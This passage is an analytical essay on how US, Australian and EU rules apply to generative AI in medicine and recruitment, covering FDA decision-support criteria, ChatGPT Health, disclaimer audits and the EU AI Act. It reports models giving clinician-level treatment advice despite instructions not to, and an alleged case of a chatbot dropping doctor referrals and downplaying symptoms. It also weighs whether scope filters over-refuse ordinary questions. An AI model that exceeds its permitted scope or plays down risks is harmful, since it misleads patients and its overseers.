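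The TGA asks people who report a product to include screenshots, which show its actual output, but complaints are a poor way to measure this kind of behaviour. Suppose a scribe handles 100,000 consultations a month and adds an unrequested suggestion to 1% of the notes, and one in 1,000 of those suggestions is reported. The scribe would make 1,000 such suggestions a month, and the regulator would receive one report. The true reporting rate could be even lower, because a doctor who finds a suggestion helpful has no reason to complain about it.

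Inspections can uncover what complaints to the regulator do not, as at iRhythm, but inspectors need records to examine. Exer had no procedure for handling complaints. The maker of a generative product might have much better evidence in a log of every request and answer, but never sort the requests by whether they were on the task list.

The delay also varies. WHOOP heard from the FDA within weeks because it had announced its feature prominently and then explained it to the agency in person. iRhythm's customers complained for about three years before the inspection. A regulator that relies on companies' claims will tend to first reach the companies that publicize their products most, even if other companies' products do more harm.

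The usual remedy in an enforcement letter, removing a marketing claim, also works badly for general-purpose models. Deleting "high-risk" from a heart patch's website may stop some doctors from ordering it for the wrong patient, but deleting "diagnosis" from an AI scribe's website doesn't change the model's ability to diagnose. It would be more useful to require the maker to run a fixed set of out-of-scope requests before each release and report how many the product answered, along with the counts from real use. The TGA's preference for design measures over warnings is consistent with this approach, though its guidance on scribes does not set such a test.

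As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly penalised a named generative AI product for going beyond its approved uses. The Australian action comes closest, but it concerns scribes that allegedly needed approval and never had it, so they had no approved uses to exceed. Very few generative AI products have a list of approved uses, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of whether such products stay within their limits.

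## General chatbots that give medical advice without any approval

The FDA and WHOOP disagreed for more than a year over one blood pressure feature. A general chatbot can discuss blood pressure and almost any other medical subject, yet its maker may never have to apply to the FDA. If the maker doesn't offer the chatbot for a medical purpose, the chatbot isn't a medical device, so it has no approved list of tasks to exceed.

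The UK's device regulator, the MHRA, wrote in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A model that a company develops, adapts or directs towards medical purposes probably is one. The US test of intended use leads to much the same result.

### ChatGPT Health

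On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT for health conversations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), users can upload photos and files, and connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health. The product can then explain recent test results, help someone prepare for an appointment or advise on diet and exercise. More than 260 physicians gave OpenAI feedback on the model's answers. OpenAI says the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The radio station KALW (2026) pointed out that designing it for those purposes might have brought it under FDA regulation.

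The limit is hard to apply to real questions. Suppose a user has connected blood test results that show low iron, and asks why they are always tired. A useful answer would mention the low iron as a likely cause. This would explain a test result, which OpenAI offers to do, but it would also come close to a diagnosis.

More than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health or wellness each week, according to OpenAI. In the United States, a 2024 survey found that about one adult in six consulted a chatbot for health information at least monthly. Rock Health's *Doctor Who?* more recently reported a figure of 32% of adults, double that of a year earlier, though it may count different kinds of use. The FDA has not authorised any AI device for mental health, according to Steptoe, but OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide.

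### Four criteria for decision-support software

Even software with an openly medical purpose can escape device regulation if it only supports a clinician's decisions. Congress created this exclusion in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads its four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
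2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Whether software meets the first two criteria can depend on how often someone takes a measurement. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. An ordinary phone photo becomes a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, so a tool meant to assess photos of rashes would fail the first criterion.

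The FDA changed how it interprets the criteria on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI's launch. Under the 2022 interpretation, software that gave a clinician one specific recommendation, or a risk score for a disease, generally failed the third criterion. A maker could avoid this by listing several options, even if only one made sense. The FDA still holds that a single specific output fails, but it no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic to a doctor based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

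The FDA does not extend this leniency to emergencies. It now considers urgency under the fourth criterion because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which increases under time pressure. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may therefore escape enforcement, but software that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours does not.

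The law firm Cooley calls the changes incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). That seems right for most conventional software, but the change to single recommendations matters more for chatbots, which often give one answer.

### The same question from a doctor and a patient

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot which antibiotic to give an adult with pneumonia who is allergic to penicillin. The chatbot names two drugs in order of preference, cites a guideline and explains how the allergy affected its ranking. A product sold to give such answers would probably meet the first three criteria, because it takes in text, uses ordinary medical information and gives a professional a ranked list.

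*From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a paper on liability for AI misdiagnosis, argues that language models fail the fourth criterion, which is harder to meet. The real basis of an answer is a long calculation of word probabilities that no doctor can inspect, and the model's explanation is just more generated text. The model may also invent a citation or cite a real source that doesn't support the claim.

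The point about citations is strong, because a doctor would have to open every source to find the bad ones. The point about word probabilities probably rules out too much, since the FDA accepts machine learning as a basis for recommendations if the maker describes the method, the data and the validation results in plain language. A doctor can also check a recommendation against a guideline without knowing how the software found it. The more serious problem with general chatbots is that their makers usually haven't published validation results for choosing antibiotics in pneumonia, or for most other things a doctor might ask.

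If the patient's blood pressure is falling and the doctor asks what to give right now, the product fails the fourth criterion no matter how good its sources are.

If a patient asks the same question and gets the same answer, the product fails the third criterion, which covers only recommendations to professionals. The FDA states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although it leaves some low-risk functions unregulated under other policies. The distinction is reasonable because patients are less able than professionals to notice a bad recommendation.

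Given these results, a product would count as a medical device if its maker intended it to give such answers. The criteria concern the purpose of a software function, so one answer about antibiotics does not make a general chatbot a device. OpenAI can accept that ChatGPT sometimes recommends treatments and still deny that this is its purpose.

### Weissman's experiment

In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2025, Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested whether instructions could keep a language model within non-device decision support. Weissman described the study in *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions*, on the website of Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

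The researchers tested GPT-4 and Llama-3 by posing as a clinician who enters the details of a case, asks for advice, and asks again as the patient's condition changes. Their prompts drew on the FDA's guidance and included one or several examples of answers that would not count as device output. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they ran every combination five times and counted the answers that met the criteria.

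Despite the instructions, both models gave device-like advice in many clinical settings, most often in emergencies. In a case of likely cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which Weissman considers reasonable for a bystander. Both also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which only a trained clinician should do.

The models' advice in the emergency scenarios may still have been good. "Call an ambulance and start chest compressions" counts against a model because it is a specific instruction in a time-critical situation, but someone could die if the model withheld it to stay within the rules. Weissman suggests that regulators might treat advice for bystanders differently from advice for clinicians. He also points out that nobody has clearly defined a "time-critical emergency" or what it takes to understand the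 basis of a recommendation.

The study predates the 2026 guidance. Some answers that named a single treatment might now fall under the FDA's enforcement discretion, but the emergency answers would still count as device output.

### What newer models recommend

GPT-4 and Llama-3 are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current models with the FDA's criteria. The closest substitute is *Curbside Chatbots*, in which Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) audited 41 models. They wrote 19 mental health cases in three versions, as if from a clinician, a relative or the patient. They paired each version with five questions, such as "What would you recommend for me?", and gave each prompt to every model three times, which produced 35,055 answers.

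The models adjusted their advice to the person asking. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open question, the models offered it as an option in 92% of answers to clinicians but 18% of answers to patients. When asked about medication, they offered it in 91% of answers to clinicians and 79% of answers to patients. They included a dose in 70 of 240 mentions to clinicians but only 4 of 265 to patients and relatives, whom they more often told about the need for a prescriber.

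The models were most careful with patients. This caution makes their answers safer, but it doesn't bring them within the decision-support exclusion, which doesn't cover even vague recommendations to patients. Naming a prescription drug as an option for a particular patient's disorder is close to a treatment recommendation.

Flathers and colleagues gave the models no system prompt, so their audit tested default behavior, not whether a current model would obey an instruction to avoid device-like advice. The best models in OffTopicEval followed their instructions much better than Llama did, so a repeat of Weissman's experiment could well have a different result.

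### Disclaimers as a boundary

The makers of general chatbots rely heavily on disclaimers. The terms for ChatGPT Health and Anthropic's Claude disclaim liability for the accuracy of health answers and exclude diagnosis and treatment, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. Users may never read the terms, so a disclaimer in the answer itself should be more effective.

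Medical disclaimers became rare in chatbots' answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common patient questions to models released from 2022 to 2025. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers containing such a statement fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 0.97% for those released in 2025.

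The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the size of the fall is uncertain. It added a disclaimer to 81% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, so even in 2022 disclaimers were unreliable where a wrong answer could quickly cause harm. The paper also reports a fall to 1.05% for questions about medical images, but this is inconsistent with its own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer to at least 26% of its answers for every type of image, and its rates alone would put the average of the four 2025 models at about 10%.

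Models still routinely tell people to see a doctor, which Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave each of four models the same 227 real patient queries in July 2025. In 97% of the 908 answers, the model indicated that the person should consult a medical professional, and the advice was more pressing in urgent cases.

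The 2026 audit found the same split. Overall, 11% of answers included a statement that the model was not a doctor or not qualified, while 85% recommended seeing a professional. (The second figure may be too high, since human checkers found such advice in 74% of a sample where the AI judge found it in 85%.) The rates for questions written as if by patients varied greatly between models:

| Model | Recommends a professional | States that it is not a doctor or not qualified |
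|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 28% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |

A referral tells the patient what to do next but, like a disclaimer, it doesn't limit what the model recommends.

Cautious advice can also change treatment. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered a chatbot to randomly chosen patients before their appointments, in an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. The chatbot attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests freely. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. Even so, the whole group, including those who didn't use it, was 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, from a base of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely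 to have a test, from a base of 23%. It is unclear whether this was good for them. They were not more likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but some may have gone without a drug they needed.

A chatbot may also stop referring a user to a doctor during a long conversation. A 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, described in EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, alleges that ChatGPT first told a man to see a physician but later stopped doing so. According to the complaint, the chatbot recommended specific drug regimens and played down his symptoms before he had a near-fatal blood clot in the lung. These are only allegations, but tests based on single questions would not detect such a failure.

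A disclaimer also carries less legal weight than a product's design, as WHOOP found. A chatbot's design includes what its maker trained and tested the model to do.

### Does repeated use show what a product is for?

Some critics think the FDA could already act. Martin (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argues that the intended use of ChatGPT Health includes diagnosis from symptoms, because OpenAI has not restricted the product's design enough to prevent this. On this view, a company intends a use if it knows millions of people will use its product that way and does little to stop them. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, make a similar case for regulating chatbots that behave like therapists.

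US rules leave some room for this argument, because the protection for makers who merely know about off-label use doesn't mention patients. OpenAI also has more than general knowledge of such use, because it counts the people who ask about health.

One objection is that this would regulate general information. People have long looked up their symptoms in search engines, encyclopedias and home medical guides, as the publishers know. If foreseeable medical use were enough to require FDA clearance, search engines would have to get it or stop returning medical pages. Many people would lose a cheap source of help, including those who can't easily see a doctor. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) welcomes light regulation partly because consumers want direct access to diagnostics.

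This is a good objection to a test based on the number of users, but a narrower test could avoid it. Weissman contrasts "What is pneumonia?", which a chatbot can answer about as well as an encyclopedia, with the question of how to treat a particular patient's pneumonia now. A regulator could leave general questions unregulated and consider whether the maker designed the product to give advice about an individual, for example by asking for blood test results, which an encyclopedia doesn't do.

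By that test, ChatGPT Health is much closer to being a device than ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI built it for health questions, invites users to connect their medical records, and tests the model on health conversations. These are OpenAI's own choices, so the FDA wouldn't need to infer the product's purpose from how people use it. But much of what OpenAI advertises, such as preparing questions for an appointment, isn't diagnosis or treatment, and the FDA might decide that the rest poses too little risk to pursue.

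The narrower test also has a practical problem, because users ask general and personal questions in the same text box, often in the same conversation. A maker who wanted to avoid giving personal advice would need a filter like those that makers of approved products use, and that filter would probably refuse many ordinary health questions by mistake.

### Where refused users go

When an approved product refuses a request, the user can ask an unapproved one within seconds. For example, the UpDoc patient whose app locks because of a swollen calf still doesn't know how much insulin to take that evening. A general chatbot might calculate a dose from the patient's glucose readings. The FDA's guidance lists software that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose as an example of a device, but a chatbot with no stated medical purpose can do the same calculation without clearance.

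UpDoc and the general chatbot may use the same model, since UpDoc reportedly used GPT-4 in 2024. In that case the approval would cover the fixed calculator, the clinician's settings and the lock, none of which would apply when the patient opened the general chatbot instead. The chatbot may also have more information about the patient than it used to, since US users of ChatGPT Health can connect their medical records. This could improve its answers, but also make its wrong answers more persuasive.

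Patients can also use specialised chatbots. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) found 6,233 medical chatbots in OpenAI's store, where anyone can publish a customised version of ChatGPT. About 86% had held fewer than 100 conversations, but 15 had held at least 100,000. The researchers used automated scoring on a sample of 1,500 and found that about half broke OpenAI's policies, though this figure is rough because they set the cut-off by grouping the scores statistically. A chatbot advertised for diagnosis has a weaker legal position than ChatGPT because its creator has stated a medical purpose, but a regulator would struggle to pursue thousands of small publishers.

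The case for making an approved product refuse out-of-scope questions is weaker if refused users ask a general chatbot instead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that for one kind of out-of-scope question the approved product's answer would cause harm in 2% of cases, a general chatbot's answer in 4%, and waiting for a clinician in 1%. Refusing would halve the harm if every refused user waited, but double it if they all asked the chatbot. Answering and refusing would cause equal harm if a third of refused users asked the chatbot and the rest waited. There seem to be no published figures for how many refused users turn to a chatbot, and the number probably depends on how quickly they can reach a clinician.

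A maker can't safely let its product answer everything, because it would then be offering a use that nobody has validated. It can give patients an easier alternative to a chatbot, for example by connecting a locked-out UpDoc patient to a nurse who can see the insulin plan. That costs money that a competitor claiming no medical purpose doesn't have to spend. The current rules therefore give companies a reason to keep their products general and disclaim medical use, even though a company that seeks approval has to show much more about what its product does.

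## The EU AI Act: a list of high-risk uses applied to general-purpose systems

Keeping a chatbot general and disclaiming sensitive uses may protect its maker less under the EU's AI Act than under US device law. Under draft guidelines from 2026, a chatbot counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

An FDA clearance lists what a product may do, whereas the AI Act lists uses that trigger heavy duties and leaves most other uses lightly regulated or unregulated. The maker of a general-purpose system can therefore avoid those duties by keeping the system out of the listed uses, without limiting it to a fixed set of tasks.

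### Two routes to the high-risk category

The classification rules, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, give two ways for an AI system to be high-risk. One is to be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale, as it does for many medical devices.

A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses named in each area count. A system for a listed use is exempt if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them, never qualifies for this exemption.

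Both routes depend on a system's "intended purpose". The Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and offers it under its own name. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The provider of a high-risk system has to plan for such misuse, but it does not by itself make a system high-risk. Unlike the US rule on intended use, the EU definition does not expressly count a product's design as evidence of its purpose.

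Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties that do not depend on how the model is used. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. Wang and colleagues argue that rules aimed at models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because the features shared by all of a model's applications are mostly technical, such as the model's size. An employer who wants to know whether a chatbot judges job applicants fairly would probably learn little from a general description of the model.

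### How the drafters dealt with general-purpose systems

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal assumed that a provider could say what its system was for, and it had no separate rules for general-purpose systems. A company that changed the purpose of a system already classed as high-risk would have become that system's provider. The proposal did not clearly cover a company that put any other system to a high-risk use.

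In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a text that would instead have extended the high-risk requirements, in adapted form, to general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk ways. A provider could avoid these requirements by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it was invalid if the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. A provider that learned of misuse also had to take proportionate steps to stop it.

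The good-faith condition could have invalidated most exclusions for a popular chatbot, because a company with millions of users nearly always has reason to expect some misuse.

The final Act of 2024 dropped the rule that a possible high-risk use is enough to bring a general-purpose system under the high-risk requirements. Lawmakers put the duties for models in their own chapter and made anyone who adapts a general-purpose system to a listed use responsible for that system. The exclusion survived in two weaker forms. A use that the provider's materials consistently rule out is not part of the intended purpose, and a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk use need not help a company that puts the system to such a use anyway. Neither form includes the 2022 duty to act against known misuse.

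### The draft guidelines on exclusions

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, more than three months after the legal deadline. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and the final version may differ. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

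Under the draft, a system's intended purpose depends on everything the provider publishes about it. If these materials present the system as broadly applicable, and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. For instance, a provider could not rely on terms that forbid using its chatbot for hiring decisions if its website shows a recruiter asking the chatbot for the five best CVs.

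In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and says it "may set a high bar" for their makers. The firm notes that many makers advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public administration, which all touch areas in Annex III.

Judging the whole presentation is sensible, because otherwise a provider could market a system for a use and disclaim that use in one sentence that few customers read. But the draft may go further than the Act allows. Under the draft, a use that the provider never mentions can become an intended purpose partly because it is foreseeable, but the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider has specified. A provider could plausibly challenge this in court.

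The draft also focuses on what the maker writes. A company could exclude recruitment in every document and still sell a chatbot that ranks CVs on request. The company would have a better case if the chatbot reliably refused, since the feasibility of the use is a factor under the draft, but the draft does not require refusal for an exclusion to be valid.

### One chatbot in a recruitment office

Annex III includes AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people. The European Commission gives examples of recruitment systems that are and are not high-risk, and the table turns some of them into requests that someone might type into the same chatbot. These requests only approximate the Commission's examples, because the Act classifies systems, not single requests.

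| Request | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Rank these applicants by suitability | High-risk |
| Put the details in these CVs into a searchable database | Listed use, but exempt |
| Write a job description from these tasks and qualifications | Listed use, but exempt |
| Decide which qualifications this job needs, then write the description | High-risk |
| Reword my CV for this vacancy (from an applicant) | Not a listed use |

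The two requests for a job description differ by only a few words, and a busy manager could type the high-risk one. A developer whose software only writes job descriptions can require users to enter a list of qualifications, but a general chatbot will usually fill in whatever the user leaves out.

The ranking tool is still high-risk even if a person makes the final decision, because the draft treats human oversight as something the Act requires of high-risk systems, not as an exemption. It also remains high-risk if an employer splits the work between several AI agents, with one extracting the applicants' details and another scoring them, because the draft assesses the combination as a single system.

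### Who becomes the provider?

Suppose a logistics company receives 400 applications for management jobs, uploads the CVs to a general chatbot, and asks it to pick the best 20 people to interview.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system that someone else made by putting its own name on the system, modifying it substantially, or changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The logistics company has done neither of the first two, but it may have changed the chatbot's purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, thinks that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk area would likely count as such a change.

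But the rule on changed purposes applies only if the chatbot was not already high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, that depends on how its maker presented it:

| How the maker presents the chatbot | Provider of the ranking system | Help that the maker owes a new provider |
|---|---|---|
| For almost any task, with no consistent exclusion | The maker | None, because there is no new provider |
| For a narrow purpose, such as marketing copy, without mentioning high-risk use | The logistics company | Documents, known failures and access for testing |
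| For many tasks, with a clear and consistent exclusion of high-risk uses | The logistics company | None under the main cooperation rule |

In the first case the logistics company is only a "deployer", an organisation that uses the system. It must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system to help choose between them. It does not have to prove that the chatbot is fit to rank people.

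The middle case will be rare for general chatbots, because few makers present them so narrowly. If the final guidelines keep this approach, makers of these chatbots will usually either be providers themselves or have excluded the high-risk use, so the Act's duty to help new providers may seldom apply to the products for which it seems most useful.

### What a new provider must prove

If the logistics company becomes the provider, it has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. It also needs a quality management system and must register the AI system. For recruitment, the company may do the assessment itself instead of using an outside body, which saves money, but it still has to find evidence that the system meets the requirements.

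Some of that evidence is hard for one employer to get. Suppose half of the 400 applicants are women and half are men, equally qualified. Even if the chatbot ignored sex, at least 14 of the 20 interview places would go to one sex about one time in nine, so a 14–6 split would be weak evidence of bias. The company could learn more by uploading the same CVs twice with the names changed, but it would find only the biases it thought to test for. The requirements also cover the system's training data, which the company has never seen.

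Article 25 is supposed to fill these gaps. The original provider stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", but must cooperate with the new one. An amendment in July 2026 specified what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

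If the maker knew that its chatbot tended to favour CVs near the start of a long upload, for example, it would have to tell the logistics company. The company could then shuffle the CVs and run the ranking several times. The duty does not override trade secrets, so the maker might still withhold details of the training data.

Matters are more complicated if the chatbot's maker rents its model from another developer. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a part of it. Schnurr writes that the employer could make an agreement with every supplier, or each company could collect information from its own supplier and pass it on. He prefers the second option because an employer may not know who all the suppliers are. An AI agent may even call an outside web service while it works, and the service's owner may not know it is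 contributing to a hiring decision. The Act barely covers what suppliers further up the chain owe one another, so Schnurr asks for guidance.

### If the maker had forbidden the use

If the maker clearly bans high-risk use, the logistics company still has all of a provider's duties but loses its right to the maker's help under the main cooperation rule. The company would also be breaking its contract. The sensible choice would be to stop and buy a recruitment product whose maker accepts responsibility for that use.

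The exclusion could therefore deter employers with a legal department quite effectively, but an employer who has never heard of Article 25 might get the ranking in seconds and notice nothing wrong.

The exclusion clause is also badly drafted. It sets aside the whole paragraph, including the sentence that says the original provider is no longer the provider. On a literal reading, an original provider that forbade the use could therefore still count as the provider. The rest of the clause covers only cooperation and documents, so lawmakers probably meant to remove just those duties.

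The separate rule on written agreements has no such exception, so a maker that owes no help under one paragraph might still face similar demands under another. Schnurr proposes that suppliers be able to rule out high-risk use under this rule too, unless they market their product for that use or have knowingly accepted it in an existing contract. This would be fairer than letting a supplier rely on its terms regardless of what it did in practice.

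### Which duties apply now

Most of the high-risk duties have not started. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, postponed them. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that lawmakers chose fixed delays in place of the Commission's proposal to link the start to readiness. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

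| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

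As of December 2026, the logistics company could therefore rank its applicants without having to meet any of the Act's high-risk duties, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. The developer of the underlying model, however, has had duties under the Act for more than a year, and the EU can now enforce them, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported in August.

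One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. That standard may help a company organise its checks, but it does not specify how accurately a chatbot must rank people.

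According to the draft guidelines, the Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date (2 August 2026 in the original text), unless their design later changes significantly. This rule suits conventional software better than a chatbot whose maker replaces the model every few months, because each replacement could count as a significant change.

### A language-model product with a CE mark

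Medical software is normally classed as high-risk under the AI Act's rules for regulated products. By putting a CE mark on a medical device, the maker declares that it meets EU law. For devices above the lowest risk class, an outside organisation called a notified body generally has to check the device first.

Prof. Valmed, a German product, is reportedly one of the first devices based on a language model to receive a CE mark. It is in class IIb, the second highest of four classes. EU device law puts decision-support software in this class if a decision based on its output could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery. Prof. Valmed's stated purpose is to help health professionals make clinical decisions. It is not for patients, and the professional remains responsible for each decision.

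This purpose seems far broader than UpDoc's insulin instructions or Aidoc's list of scan findings. A broad purpose needs broad evidence, but outsiders may be unable to check it. EU law requires makers to publish a summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and class III devices, but not for class IIb software. Anyone can look up Aidoc's error rates for each finding, however.

A product in this class will also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements from August 2028. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission may limit those requirements where they overlap with equally protective product law, and must specify the limits by 2 August 2027.

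A general chatbot that answers the same clinical questions would face these requirements only if it was a medical device. Annex III covers handling emergency calls and pricing health insurance, but not medical advice in general. The ability to recommend an antibiotic therefore apparently would not make a chatbot high-risk under the draft guidelines, although the ability to rank job applicants could.

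### Are exclusions too easy, or the duties too heavy?

The exclusion drew criticism before the Act was final. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a US research group, published a brief supported by dozens of researchers and organisations. They argued that developers of general-purpose AI should not be able to avoid responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer, because this would leave smaller companies responsible for risks they lack the access and resources to reduce.

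The draft guidelines partly address this objection, because under them an exclusion does not count if the maker's marketing contradicts it. They do not help when the marketing is consistent with the exclusion but customers ignore it. The maker may be able to see in its logs that thousands of employers are using the model to rank applicants, but Article 25 does not require it to check.

The opposite criticism is that the Act requires too much of the companies that use or build on these systems. Schnurr reports that several observers think providers in complex supply chains cannot fully comply on their own. He also worries that suppliers who find their duties uncertain or excessive may refuse to serve high-risk fields, including medicine, where AI could do much good. A supplier with many customers could also receive many broad requests for information. His paper belongs to a series supported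 by companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in limiting such duties, though he alone is responsible for its conclusions. The concern about the number of requests is reasonable, and publishing the same test results for all customers would partly address it.

Both criticisms have merit, because an exclusion requires little of the maker but leaves the full burden of proof with a company that knows much less about the system. Lawmakers could improve this by restoring the 2022 duty to act on known misuse, and by accepting an exclusion only if the maker has tested how often its product still performs the excluded task. The product would not need to refuse every excluded request, since that would probably mean turning away many applicants who only wanted help with their own CVs.

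## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper: testing broad competence

Listing uses in advance is hard for a product that can attempt almost anything, as the EU found when drafting its law. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. It considers letting a maker show that its product is broadly competent, much as a medical graduate does, instead of testing it on everything a user might ask.

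The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance, and the agency leaves open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The public could answer the paper's 26 questions until 19 October under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the consultation would inform future guidance.

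That guidance could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and its main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, it made policy through individual decisions, including those on the first predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which appeared as early as 2020. The FDA may again clear particular products before it issues any general rule.

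### Why examine a device like a doctor?

Reviewers usually expect a maker to test software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. The FDA wrote that the range for generative products "may be too large for such testing to be practical", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Similarly, no exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so examiners test a sample of knowledge and skills, and senior doctors supervise trainees as they treat real patients. The FDA described its approach as "inspired, at a high level," by this system, Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported.

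For a device, the equivalent before sale would have two parts. "Benchmarking" means running the product through fixed, reusable tests outside the clinic, and "clinical confirmation" means checking it in real or realistic use. The law firm WSGR stresses that both would apply to the finished product, not to the foundation model alone. Makers put most of their limits on scope in the prompt, the filters and the interface, so a test of the bare model would miss them.

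The idea is less new than the comparison with doctors suggests. Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the two parts are essentially verification and validation, which device makers already do. Lenz adds that pass marks should come from the product's design requirements, but that the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a product whose outputs vary.

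### Placing the herb app on the risk grid

The amount of evidence needed would depend on a function's position on a grid with two axes. The first is whether the function gives information without directing anyone, directs someone towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The second is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output.

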